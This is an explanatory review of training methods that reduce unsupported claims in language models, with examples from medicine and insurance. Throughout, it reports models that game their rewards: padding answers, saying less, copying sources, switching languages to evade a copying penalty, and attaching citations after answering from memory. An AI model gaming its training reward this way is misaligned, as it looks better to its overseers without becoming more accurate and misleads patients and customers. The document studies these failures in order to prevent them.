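In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of training on everyday clinical work. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on example answers, then trained them further with DPO. The table shows Llama 3's results. The F1 scores measure how well the model assigned labels and are unrelated to F1@K.

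| Task | How the researchers graded it | Untrained | Supervised | Then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting urinary infections | Doctors' labels (F1) | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Choosing who answers a patient's message | A doctor's labels (F1) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Judging how urgent a message is | A doctor's labels (F1) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Naming a diagnosis or treatment | Doctors compared answers with a key | 7% | 28% | 36% |
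| Summarising discharge notes | GPT-4's rating out of 5 | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 |

DPO improved Llama 3's results on four of the five tasks, but not on the simple labelling task. The same was true of Mistral, except that DPO didn't help with urgency either. DPO took about two to four times as much computing time as supervised fine-tuning.

The study is less relevant to factuality than its subject suggests. In the first three tasks, the model only outputs a label, so it makes no claims that could lack support. The questions about diagnosis and treatment are the most relevant because doctors judged whether the answer was right, but they judged one final answer instead of each claim.

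Unsupported claims matter most in summaries, but Savage and colleagues had GPT-4 give each summary a single quality rating rather than checking each claim against the notes. GPT-4 had also written the better summaries in the training pairs, while Llama 2 7B had written the worse ones. A model could therefore score higher just by learning to write more like GPT-4, even if it invented as many doses as before.

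## Reinforcement learning with a reward for checked claims

Developers usually build DPO's pairs before training starts, so the pairs reflect the mistakes the model made then, not the ones it makes later. DPO also ignores how much better one answer is than the other. Reinforcement learning avoids both problems because it scores new answers throughout training. For factuality, this score, called the reward, comes largely from a verifier.

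### How the training loop works

Most of the research below uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024 for teaching models mathematics. With a reward for checked claims, each round has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, usually between three and eight.
2. The verifier splits each answer into claims, checks them and turns the verdicts into a reward.
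3. A program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The difference is the answer's advantage.
4. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one. The larger the advantage, the stronger the push.

For a group of N answers with rewards r₁ to r_N, the formula is:

Advantage of answer i = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

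The original version also divides this by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model writes four answers to the question about painkillers and apixaban, and the reward is precision. If the four score 0.75, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.55, the average is 0.65 and the advantages are +0.10, −0.15, +0.15 and −0.10. Training makes the first and third answers more likely and the other two less likely.

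Comparing answers to the same question accounts for its difficulty, since a precision of 0.75 may be excellent for a question about a rare disease but poor for one about the common cold. If all four answers get the same reward, however, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. GRPO also limits how much the model can change in one round, and it usually penalises drift from the starting version, much as β does in DPO.

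Like DPO, GRPO treats an answer as a whole, so when an answer's reward is above its group's average, GRPO also makes any unsupported claims in it more likely. Over many groups, though, a claim that tends to lower an answer's reward below the average should become rarer.

In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. GPT-4o listed the claims in each conversation once, in advance. The model then wrote three notes per conversation, and the reward was the F1 score combining the share of the note's claims that the conversation supported with the share of the conversation's claims that the note contained. Clinical notes are convenient for this kind of reward because the conversation supplies the list of facts, so the reward needs no fixed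 number K.

Precision on conversations held back from training rose from 84.4 to 89.9 per cent, and recall from 64.6 to 69.2 per cent. Both also rose on a second dataset not used in training. The same tool scored the notes in training and in the test, so an outside judge is a useful check. GPT-5 preferred the trained model's notes for completeness and brevity and counted fewer hallucinations in them, but its preferences on factuality were almost evenly split. The paper's abstract is more favourable, reporting a preference on factuality too. For Thai clinical notes, *ASCRIBE* (2026) uses five rewards, including a similar F1 and one for clinical significance.

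### Padding and saying less

A general health question comes with no list of facts to cover. A developer might therefore take a score for the overall quality of the answer and subtract a penalty for unsupported claims:

Reward = task score − α × (unsupported claims ÷ all claims)

Here α sets the strength of the penalty. A model can lower the penalty in two ways without correcting anything.

The model can reduce the penalty by padding the answer with filler claims, which are supported but do not help answer the question. In the earlier example, three of the 12 claims about painkillers were unsupported, including the claim that an adult can take 6 grams of paracetamol a day, so the penalty is 0.25α. If the model adds 12 filler claims, such as that apixaban is a blood thinner and that children should not have access to medicines, the penalty falls to 0.125α, but the patient still reads that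 6 grams a day is fine.

The model can also avoid the penalty by saying less. Suppose it cuts the answer down to one correct sentence and the task score falls from 0.80 to 0.60. With no penalty, the short answer gets a reward of 0.60, while the full one gets 0.80 − 0.25α. If α is above 0.8, the short answer gets the higher reward, and the model learns to leave out the nine supported claims along with the three unsupported ones.

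Both are forms of reward hacking, which means raising the training score without gaining the quality it was meant to measure.

### Baichuan-M3: checking claims during training

*Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes both failures and a reward designed to prevent them. Baichuan-M3 is a 235-billion-parameter medical model that the Chinese company Baichuan released in early 2026. Its predecessor, M2, had learned mainly from rubrics. As its scores levelled off, M2 tended to add rarer clinical details that could earn the last few points but made hallucinations more likely.

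Rubrics still supply M3's task score. Each criterion has a weight between −10 and 10, and a language model decides which criteria an answer meets:

Task score = (points earned − lowest possible points) ÷ sum of all weights, ignoring their signs

For example, a rubric might give 10 points for asking about kidney function and 5 for suggesting paracetamol, and deduct 5 for recommending ibuprofen. An answer that only asks about kidney function earns 10 points, which is 15 above the lowest possible total of −5. Dividing 15 by the sum of the weights' absolute values, 20, gives a task score of 0.75.

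A separate verifier checks the facts, and its first part is a claim extractor. GPT-5 extracted claims well but too slowly for training, so the team taught a model with 8 billion parameters to imitate it. The small model finds 72.8 per cent of the claims that GPT-5 finds, so more than a quarter of GPT-5's claims go unchecked during training. A similar model that was not taught to imitate GPT-5 finds 30.5 per cent. Of the small model's claims, 45.6 per cent have no match in GPT-5's list. Some may be real claims that GPT-5 missed, and others may be errors.

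The verifier then searches medical sources such as clinical guidelines, more than once if necessary, and labels each claim supported, refuted or uncertain. One round of training can produce thousands of claims, and searching for every one would be too slow and expensive. But different answers to the same question repeat many of the same facts, so the system stores its labels and reuses them. For each new claim, it looks first for an identical stored claim and then for one with a similar meaning. As the store grew, the share of claims with a stored label rose from below 40 per cent to around 80 per cent, and searches fell by about 85 per cent.

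Matching claims by meaning is risky in medicine. "Take 5 mg of apixaban twice a day" and "take 2.5 mg of apixaban twice a day" are nearly the same sentence, so the system may give one the verdict it stored for the other. This could reward the model for stating the wrong dose for a patient with weak kidneys. Dou and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that the next stage of processing addresses it, but that stage also groups claims by similarity, so it probably would not separate the two doses.

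### A penalty that depends on the task score

To calculate the factuality penalty, the system first groups claims that mean roughly the same thing and keeps one from each group. Repeating a safe statement in different words therefore no longer dilutes the errors. Each remaining claim gets a salience weight w, which is its highest similarity to any sentence in the answer. The penalty is:

R_fact = − (total weight of refuted and uncertain claims) ÷ (total weight of all claims)

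The weights are meant to make errors in core statements count more than errors in marginal ones, but they measure similarity of text, not clinical importance. A claim that takes up a whole sentence gets a weight close to 1, while a wrong dose inside a long sentence about something else may get less. The formula also doesn't prevent every kind of padding, because twelve different safe facts, each in its own sentence, would all count almost fully in the denominator. The rubrics may catch some of this padding, because the team adds new criteria during training when it finds the model exploiting the old ones, and it lists verbosity among the problems.

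The most distinctive part of the design is a gate that turns the penalty on only when the answer is already good:

Reward = R_task + λ × R_fact

λ = σ( 10 × (R_task − 0.85) / 0.20 )

R_task is the task score, and σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. The team chose 0.85 as the midpoint between two thresholds, 0.75 and 0.95, after looking at the task scores answers received. The table shows the gate at four task scores and the reward for an answer in which a quarter of the weighted claims are unsupported.

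| Task score | Gate (λ) | Reward if all claims are supported | Reward if a quarter are unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.0006 | 0.70 | 0.700 |
| 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.781 |
| 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.725 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.702 |

At 0.70 the penalty is practically zero, so a model that is still learning to give useful answers gains nothing by shortening them. But a mediocre answer can also contain invented doses and receive almost no penalty.

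The last column also shows that, with a quarter of its claims unsupported, an answer gets a higher reward at a task score of 0.80 than at 0.95, because the better answer receives nearly the full penalty. A model that could not remove its unsupported claims would therefore get a higher reward by answering slightly worse. Under the formula, this can happen only when more than 8 per cent of the weighted claims are unsupported. M3's average before this training was close to that level, so the effect probably matters mainly for its worst answers.

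### What the factuality reward changed

Baichuan tested the result on HealthBench-Hallu, a benchmark it built. The models answer HealthBench's questions without search tools, and a verifier then checks every claim in their answers.

| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2 | 60.1 | 5.73% | 5.43% |
| Baichuan-M3 without the factuality reward | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
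| Baichuan-M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |
| GPT-5.2 High | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |

The factuality reward cut both refuted and uncertain claims by almost half and lowered the HealthBench score by about one point. Baichuan reports that M3 has the lowest hallucination rate of the models it compared, at 3.5 per cent, counting each uncertain claim as half a refuted one. GPT-5.2 had a very slightly lower rate of refuted claims.

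The test uses the same kind of pipeline as the training, but with GPT-5 as the extractor and fresh searches instead of stored verdicts. If the searches tend to miss a certain kind of evidence, the model will learn to avoid claims that depend on it, and this will appear as an improvement in the test. The rates are also shares of all claims, so padding answers with correct claims would lower them, and the comparison doesn't include the number of claims per answer. The halving is good evidence that the reward works as intended, but weaker evidence that M3's answers contain half as many errors.

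A separate experiment compared three rewards from the same starting point. With the task score alone, the HealthBench score reached about 0.68, but the hallucination rate rose to 8 per cent. Adding the simple penalty reduced hallucinations but sharply lowered the score, as one would expect from a model that has learned to say less. The full design reduced hallucinations to about 3.5 per cent and kept the score at around 0.665. The experiment tested the grouping, the weights and the gate together, so it doesn't show which of them mattered most.

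Dou and colleagues also used probes to estimate what the model had stored about each claim, and compared this with what it wrote. The two agreed for 88.3 per cent of supported claims. For refuted claims, agreement rose to 44.9 per cent after the factuality training. The researchers call a refuted claim that matches what the model had stored an "honest error", since the model is repeating a mistake it has learned. They conclude that the training brought the model's output closer to what it had already stored, without adding new knowledge.

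The rise fits that explanation, but they go too far in calling the remaining errors predominantly honest, because in 55 per cent of refuted claims the model's text still differed at least partly from what it had stored.

If the explanation is right, this kind of training could teach an insurance chatbot not to invent a £5,000 limit on cover for finding leaks, but it couldn't teach it what a particular customer's policy says.

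### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

A reward can also discourage short or irrelevant answers directly. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta developed such a reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. These models had become much better at mathematics but worse at facts. On six sets of questions that call for long answers, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B had precision 10 and 13 percentage points lower, respectively, than their non-reasoning counterparts.

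Their reward has three terms:

Reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B

- F is the number of supported claims and T is the number of all claims, so the first term is close to precision.
- The second term rewards detail. Because of the logarithm, the fiftieth supported claim adds much less than the fifth.
- B is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than the original model's answer to the same question, and 0 otherwise.
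- λ and μ set the weights of the last two terms.

An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The researchers added the 1 in the first denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but it also favours longer answers. In the earlier comparison, the answer with three supported claims out of three now scores 3/4 (0.75), which is lower than the 18/21 (0.86) for the answer with 18 out of 20.

The last term discourages the model from changing the subject. In an early experiment, the model answered the question "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law, which made the answer detailed and precise but nearly useless.

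The original VeriScore was also slow, taking about two minutes to check an answer. Checking claims in parallel cut this to under five seconds, with 32 graphics processors used just to extract and verify claims.

After a supervised stage, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 questions, with four answers to each. The table gives averages over the six test sets. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred an answer to the original model's, so a figure below 50 per cent means that it usually preferred the original.

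| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond Meta's own | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| GRPO, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| GRPO, precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| GRPO, precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| GRPO, all three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

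The version with the highest precision was the least preferred. It also made more supported claims than the original model, so anyone who looked only at precision and detail would have picked it. The researchers read its answers and found that it had added general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. For their main model, they chose the version rewarded for precision and relevance, with no separate reward for detail.

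DPO nearly matched that model's precision, so GRPO's advantage was mainly in helpfulness. Part of this advantage came from the relevance term, which had no equivalent in the choice of DPO pairs. With precision as the only reward, GRPO still outperformed DPO in all three columns, but its lead in helpfulness was much smaller.

Different language models checked the answers in training and in the test, but both used VeriScore's method, and no people checked the answers. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) retested the reinforcement learning method, under the name FactGRPO, with a tenth of the training. It found that the reward still rises with the number of filler claims.

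### Medical rewards that count only relevant claims

The term B rates the answer as a whole, so an answer with one good paragraph can score well despite several irrelevant ones. In *G-CARL*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) judge the relevance of each claim separately. Their model, developed at Baidu, explains medical reports to patients, who upload a photograph of the report and ask a question. A claim counts as valid only if it is both supported and relevant to the report or the question. A true remark about the history of apixaban would therefore lower the precision of an answer about painkillers instead of raising it.

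The factuality reward is the F1 of this stricter precision and a recall at K. A language model sets K for each case, based on how many valid claims an informative answer should contain. A second reward comes from a checklist of what the patient in that case needs to hear, which a language model drafts and clinicians correct. An answer can lose points for ignoring the patient's main worry, for example.

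The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL 8B, a model that reads text and images. Recall here is the share of checklist items that the answers met.

| Training | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the developer's own | 93.5% | 60.7% |
| Supervised | 94.2% | 63.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one overall score from a judge | 95.9% | 65.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, claim reward without checklist | 95.8% | 62.8% |
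| Reinforcement learning, claim reward and checklist | 96.6% | 72.2% |

Most of the gain is in recall, and it depends on the checklist. Without the checklist, the claim reward was no more precise than the judge's score, which is much simpler. Three clinicians compared answers to 250 cases without knowing which model wrote them. They preferred the full method's answers to those from supervised training and from the judge's score.

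Xie and colleagues use a looser definition of "supported" than most. A claim passes if the evidence backs it, or if it is consistent with the evidence and nothing contradicts it. Where there is no explicit evidence, the verifier can accept a claim that reflects medical consensus. This avoids penalising common medical knowledge that the search misses. In insurance the same rule could do serious harm, because a promise to pay £5,000 towards the cost of finding leaks could pass simply because the policy doesn't mention that cost.

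### Making correct answers depend on their evidence

Rewarding a model only for its final answer can make its justification worse. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B to search medical sources, write a summary in which every claim cites a search result, and then answer the question. When the reward depended only on a correct final answer, the model learned to answer from memory and attach sources afterwards. Accuracy rose from 69.6 to 74.6 per cent, but the share of claims that had no citation, or one that did not support them, rose from 16.5 to 31.8 per cent.

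The fix is a gate that works in the opposite direction to Baichuan's. The model gets credit for a correct answer only if every claim passes a check against its own citation. A small entailment model estimates the probability that the cited text supports the claim, and the claim passes if that probability is above 0.7. The rewards below assume an average probability of 0.9 when all the claims pass, and omit two smaller terms for the quality and number of searches.

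| Final answer | All claims pass | At least one claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45 | −0.25 |
| Wrong | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | −0.25 |

A wrong answer with sound citations therefore receives a higher reward than a correct answer with a single bad citation. One justification is that a doctor can check the wrong answer against its sources and notice that something is missing.

With the gate, the share of claims without proper support fell to 4.7 per cent, and accuracy was 75.1 per cent. When the researchers removed the gate but kept the reward for supported claims, the share was 12.8 per cent. The judge was GPT-5.5, which had no part in the training. Two physicians who reviewed 300 claims found a similar gap between the gated and ungated models.

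Another test suggests that the gated model relied on its evidence. Replacing the search results with results for unrelated questions lowered accuracy by 16.6 percentage points for the gated model but by only 5.2 for the model trained on answers alone. However, doubling the weight of the reward for supported claims made the model hedge more and lowered accuracy by about one point.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MARCH*, go further and make the whole reward all-or-nothing. An answer gets 0 if every checked claim matches the documents and −1 otherwise. Their training data includes biomedical questions, and the checks concentrate on numbers, which models often misquote. One copy of the model turns each claim into a question, and another answers it from the documents without seeing the original answer, so a plausible but wrong figure can't influence the check.

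An all-or-nothing reward gives a model a strong incentive to make fewer claims. If each claim has a 95 per cent chance of passing, independently of the others, an answer with three claims passes 86 per cent of the time and one with 12 claims only 54 per cent. MedAgent-R1's rule creates the same incentive, although its researchers found that the claims in its summaries came to cover more of the evidence physicians had listed.

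### When the verifier is wrong

All these rewards depend on verdicts that are sometimes wrong. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) audited claims that a verifier had flagged in answers about heart disease. Only 45 to 51 per cent of the flagged claims were real hallucinations, depending on how the system divided and filtered the guidelines.

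Even a fairly accurate verifier can produce a figure like this. Suppose it flags 90 per cent of unsupported claims and 5 per cent of supported ones. If 200 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, it flags 180 of them along with 40 supported claims, so 82 per cent of its flags are right. If training then reduces the unsupported claims to 50 in 1,000, the same verifier flags 45 of them and about 48 supported claims, so more than half of its flags are wrong. As the model improves, a larger share of the penalty falls on supported claims.

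GRPO cancels some of these errors. If every answer in a group contains the same wrongly rejected claim, all the rewards fall by similar amounts and the advantages barely change. But if only two of four answers contain it, training favours the two without it. If earlier verdicts are stored and reused, the mistake can recur each time the claim appears. The model may then eventually stop making a true and useful statement, such as a warning about a rare side effect that the searches failed to confirm.

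## Training a model to keep to the documents it is given

A web search can miss the evidence for a true claim. This is less of a problem when the answer has to come from one customer's policy or one patient's record, because the developer can put that text in the model's input and check every claim against it. But models still invent things when they have the right text, so developers also train them to keep to it.

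### Why retrieval alone does not stop invention

Even when a search finds the right pages of a customer's home policy, the model may misread them and tell someone who was away for six weeks that the 30-day limit on empty homes does not apply. It may fill a gap from its training data, such as telling the customer that the insurer will pay £5,000 towards finding a leak when the policy doesn't mention that cost. If the search also returns a page from the insurer's premium policy, which does pay for finding leaks, the model may merge the two policies and tell a customer with the basic policy that they have that cover.

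A merged answer is probably the hardest of these errors to catch, because a passage in the input supports the claim. A verifier will accept the claim unless it names the policy and the verifier checks it against that policy alone.

Tamber and colleagues note that models often add unsupported or contradictory statements even when they are given relevant text. In late 2025, Vectara had models summarise more than 7,700 articles and told them to use only the article. Its scorer, HHEM, rejected more than 10 per cent of the summaries by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several other reasoning models. HHEM makes many mistakes, so the exact rates are uncertain.

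Models are especially likely to ignore a text that contradicts what they learned in pre-training. In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, He, Yen and colleagues (2025) gave models lists of facts and asked for biographies containing all of those facts and no others. Llama 3.1 8B scored 83.5 out of 100 when the facts were true of the person, but only 23.7 when the researchers swapped the names so that, for example, Oscar Wilde became the discoverer of quantum mechanics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.0 on the swapped biographies because it kept declining to write something false.

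Insurance policies are less strange, but a milder version of the same conflict may explain why the models Dsouza and colleagues tested did worse on in-house rules that would surprise an outsider.

He and colleagues also cite research showing that ordinary supervised fine-tuning can make models rely less on supplied text. Many training examples include a document that the model doesn't need, because it already knows the answer. As training goes on, these examples increasingly determine what the model learns.

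The remedy is to train the model on examples that pair a question and one or more documents with an answer containing only claims the documents support. This also avoids the problem in the FLAME experiment, where the model learned to imitate details from texts that its training input did not include.

### Precise Information Control

He et al. call their version of this task Precise Information Control (PIC). To make scoring easier, they replace the documents with a list of short claims. In the full setting, the answer must contain every claim on the list and nothing else. In the partial setting, the answer may leave claims out but may not add any.

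A language model extracts the claims from the answer and compares them with the list. The score is precision alone in the partial setting and F1 in the full setting, where recall is measured against the list instead of a fixed number K.

The partial setting is closer to a real insurance question, because customers don't want the whole policy repeated. But if the 30-day exclusion is a separate claim on the list, an answer that mentions the cover for burst pipes and omits the exclusion still gets full marks. To close this serious gap, an insurer would have to specify which claims each question requires.

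The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B in two stages. For supervised fine-tuning, they took existing examples of biographies, summaries and long answers, and extracted claims from either the source document or the model answer. They put those claims in the input and kept only the examples whose answers closely matched the claims.

Preference training came next. The researchers randomly dropped some claims from each list and had the model write a new answer from the rest. Suppose a list says that a policy covers burst pipes, excludes homes left empty for more than 30 days, and pays up to £5,000 towards finding a leak. The original answer states all three. If the £5,000 claim drops out, the new answer should state only the other two. These two answers can form either of two pairs:

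| Claims in the input | Better answer | Worse answer | Fault in the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Original | New | Omits the £5,000 |
| Two, without the £5,000 | New | Original | Adds the £5,000 |

The original answer is better in one pair and worse in the other, and only the input differs. To do well across many such pairs, a model has to compare the answer with the input, because always favouring answers that include sums of money, or always favouring those that omit them, won't work.

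Only one of the two pairs goes into the training data. Dropping claims at random can remove the whole point of an answer, and training should not then favour the new one. A separate model therefore estimates how well each answer fits the question:

Score = σ( average log-probability of the original − average log-probability of the new answer )

The averages cover a fixed number of tokens, such as 20, at the end of each answer. The function σ is the same as in the DPO loss. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the original counts as the better answer; otherwise, the new one does.

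The table gives average results, in per cent, on six tasks in the full setting and two in the partial setting. An answer counts as error-free in the full setting if it has no additions or omissions, and in the partial setting if it has no additions.

| Model | F1, full | Error-free, full | Precision, partial | Error-free, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 3.7 | 73.6 | 36.7 |
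| After supervised fine-tuning | 81.9 | 11.7 | 87.6 | 57.8 |
| After preference training | 91.0 | 28.0 | 93.3 | 52.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, untrained | 82.5 | 13.1 | 74.3 | 49.5 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 90.5 | 27.9 | 90.2 | 67.7 |

The small model matched GPT-4o, a much stronger model at the time, on both average scores. Part of the gain in the full setting comes from the biographies with swapped names, where F1 rose from 23.7 to 81.0. On the other five tasks, the average rose from 78.2 to 93.0.

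Nearly half of the trained model's answers in the partial setting still contained at least one unsupported claim. Preference training lowered the share of error-free answers in this setting, entirely because of the news summaries, for which the share fell from 69.5 to 49.3 per cent. He and colleagues noticed that the model had trouble keeping these summaries to the required 20 to 25 words. Longer summaries contain more claims and so have more chances to include an unsupported one.

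A model could get a perfect score by copying the list. To check for this, the researchers had a judge model rate from 1 to 5 how well answers followed the instructions. Copied lists averaged 2.01, the original Llama 3.75 and the trained model 3.92, so the gains did not come from copying.

They also tested the model with real retrieval, on 948 ambiguous questions, each with several right answers. A program turned the top five Wikipedia passages into claims, some of them irrelevant or repeated. The original Llama's responses included 30.9 per cent of the right answers without the passages and 52.5 per cent with them, while the trained model's responses included 61.5 per cent with them. Training the model to keep to a text therefore also helped it find answers there, although this test doesn't measure unsupported claims.

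The main tests are easier than working with real policies, because every list is free of contradictions and contains what the answer needs. He and colleagues also acknowledge that treating the supplied text as the final authority is an extreme position. That approach suits an insurance contract better than a medical guideline that may be out of date.

### Ant Group's INS-S1

The fullest published account of this kind of training in insurance comes from Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment service Alipay. In March 2026, Zhu and colleagues described its INS-S1 models, which have 32 billion and 235 billion parameters. They divide the work of answering from documents into four skills and train each one with its own data:

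| Skill | Practice material |
|---|---|
| Declining when the evidence is missing | Reading-comprehension questions about court documents |
| Finding the right passage among distractors | A Chinese reading-comprehension dataset |
| Summarising without adding anything | News articles, with feedback from another model |
| Checking and correcting a finished answer | A Chinese fact-checking dataset |

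These skills correspond fairly well to the ways retrieval fails. Declining to answer keeps the model from filling gaps from memory, and choosing among passages should make it less likely to merge two policies. Most of the practice material is unrelated to insurance, so the model also needs insurance examples.

Ant Group generated these from lists of frequently asked questions. Pairs that a language model judged consistent became examples of how to answer, and the rest became examples of declining to answer. This uses examples that a developer would otherwise throw away.

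Sending inconsistent pairs to the declining data carries a risk, because a pair can be inconsistent for two reasons. The policy may not answer the question, for example because it doesn't mention the cost of finding leaks, and then the model should decline. But the policy may instead give a different answer, as when an old FAQ gives a limit of 60 days on empty homes and the current policy gives 30. Using that pair as declining data would teach the model to decline questions that the policy answers. Zhu and colleagues don't say how they separate the two cases.

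The researchers tested the supervised data on the smaller Qwen3 14B. Its factuality score rose from 74.80 to 81.34 with the four skills alone, to 84.99 with the insurance questions alone, and to 88.42 with both. The insurance data helped more, and adding the four skills to it raised the score by another 3.4 points. The paper reports the whole improvement as 18.21 per cent, a relative increase equal to 13.62 points. It doesn't explain how the researchers calculated the score.

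A separate set of training questions teaches the model to tell similar insurance terms apart by including wrong options, such as "cash value" where the correct answer is "sum assured". The example answers must identify the thing in question, then its attribute, then whether it meets the policy's terms, and must cite the clause. This training raised Qwen3 8B's score on questions about what an insurer is liable for from 62.70 to 92.25. The researchers introduced the wrong options and the step-by-step answers together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

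### Four versions of the reward

Reinforcement learning followed the supervised stage. On questions with a fixed answer, such as actuarial calculations, INS-S1 was rewarded for correct answers. As with MedAgent-R1, this kind of reward can make a model less faithful when used alone. In *GRACE* (2026), rewarding only task performance made a 1.7-billion-parameter model better at its tasks but lowered the faithfulness of its reasoning steps from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for faithful steps improved both.

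INS-S1 therefore also has a reward for faithfulness, which starts from the HHEM score. It took Ant Group four versions to get a usable one:

| Version | What it added | Fault that appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reward based on HHEM, which penalises unsupported content | The model copied the source word for word |
| 2 | A penalty for long runs of copied words | It mixed Chinese and English |
| 3 | A requirement to keep to one language | It repeated the same sentence structures |
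| 4 | A penalty for repetitive patterns | None reported |

Each fault was an easy way to satisfy the previous version. A copied clause almost always passes HHEM. Switching some words into English keeps the meaning but breaks up the matching runs of text, so the copying penalty no longer applies.

The paper gives no figures for the intermediate versions, but Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, measured the same behaviour. Their starting reward is the share of an answer's sentences that the supplied passages support:

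Reward = a + p × (c − a)

Here a is the share of the model's own sentences that are supported, c is the same share for copied sentences, and p is the proportion of all sentences that are copied. In one dataset, human labellers found that 12.2 per cent of the models' own sentences were unsupported, compared with 1.9 per cent of copied ones. At those rates, the expected reward is 87.8 per cent for an answer with no copying, 93.0 per cent if half the sentences are copied and 98.1 per cent if all are. The model can therefore gain more than ten points by copying every sentence, without getting better at describing a source in its own words.

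The researchers trained Qwen3.5 9B with this reward, then tried two standard defences, a penalty for drifting from the original model and a penalty for copying. In the table, an empty sentence is one that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. All figures except length are percentages.

| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Questions declined | Right answers included |
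|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the developer's own | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with drift penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

All three versions raised the reward but made the answers less useful. Penalising copying stopped most of it, but the model then declined to answer nearly two thirds of the questions. Ant Group had a similar experience, though its model avoided the penalties in different ways.

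Pham and colleagues propose giving credit to individual sentences. A sentence gets credit only if the model wrote it rather than copied it, it adds something to the question, and the passages support it. Training then compares each sentence with every other sentence in the group of answers. In one of their examples, the passages support all three sentences of an answer, but one sentence is copied and another adds nothing. Ordinary GRPO makes all three more likely, while the new method makes only the other sentence more likely.

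They tested the method on four models and five sets of questions, using evaluators not used in training. Among sentences the model wrote itself, the share that were unsupported fell by a median of 38 per cent, and the number that were supported rose by a median of 46 per cent. Two judge models rated the answers about as highly as the original model's and clearly preferred them to answers from the other training methods.

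The method would need changes for insurance because it scores a copied exclusion zero, the same as an invented one. The exact wording of an exclusion can decide a dispute, so customers often need to see it. A quotation alone isn't enough, however, if the customer needs to know that six weeks is longer than 30 days. An insurer could exempt marked quotations from the copying test and still require an explanation in the model's own words.

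### How far the INS-S1 results can be trusted

Trained with the final reward, the 32-billion-parameter model had an HHEM hallucination rate of 0.6 per cent, compared with 2.8 per cent for Qwen3 32B, the model it started from. The average score on general tests fell slightly, from 79.25 to 78.70, and the largest drop among the tests reported separately was 1.8 points, in competitive programming. In a different comparison in the same paper, the average rose from 79.22 to 80.08, so there is no clear evidence that general abilities got worse or better.

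The main problem is that HHEM supplied both the training reward and the test, so its mistakes affect both. The fall from 2.8 to 0.6 per cent shows that training improved the model's HHEM score, but it is much weaker evidence that the model invents less.

HHEM rates also depend heavily on the articles used. Vectara's older leaderboard used 1,000 fairly short articles. Rates rose sharply when it switched to longer and harder ones, and the best model at the new leaderboard's launch scored 3.3 per cent. INS-S1's 0.6 per cent therefore almost certainly comes from the older set. The test also contains no questions about a customer's cover.

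INS-S1 probably didn't get its low rate by skipping articles or writing short summaries. A copy of the older leaderboard on Ecosyste.ms, last updated in August 2025, lists an Ant Group model called Finix-S1-32B in first place, also at 0.6 per cent. The matching size and score suggest that it is INS-S1 or an earlier version, though Zhu and colleagues don't confirm this. Finix-S1-32B summarised 99.8 per cent of the articles, and its summaries were longer than those of its closest rivals.

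Ant Group's double-blind comparison on real business queries is more informative. It tested the 235-billion-parameter model against a Qwen3 235B baseline, and both models had received further training for the same insurance assistant.

| Model | Factual | Professional | Won or tied | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B with business training | 89.58% | 83.20% | 50.39% | 258 |
| INS-S1 235B with business training | 92.47% | 87.07% | 59.27% | 262 |

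The share of answers that were not factual fell from 10.4 to 7.5 per cent. The answers were about the same length, so the improvement did not come from leaving things out. If the win and tie figures come from the same comparisons, people preferred INS-S1's answer about 50 per cent of the time and the baseline's about 41 per cent, and the rest were ties.

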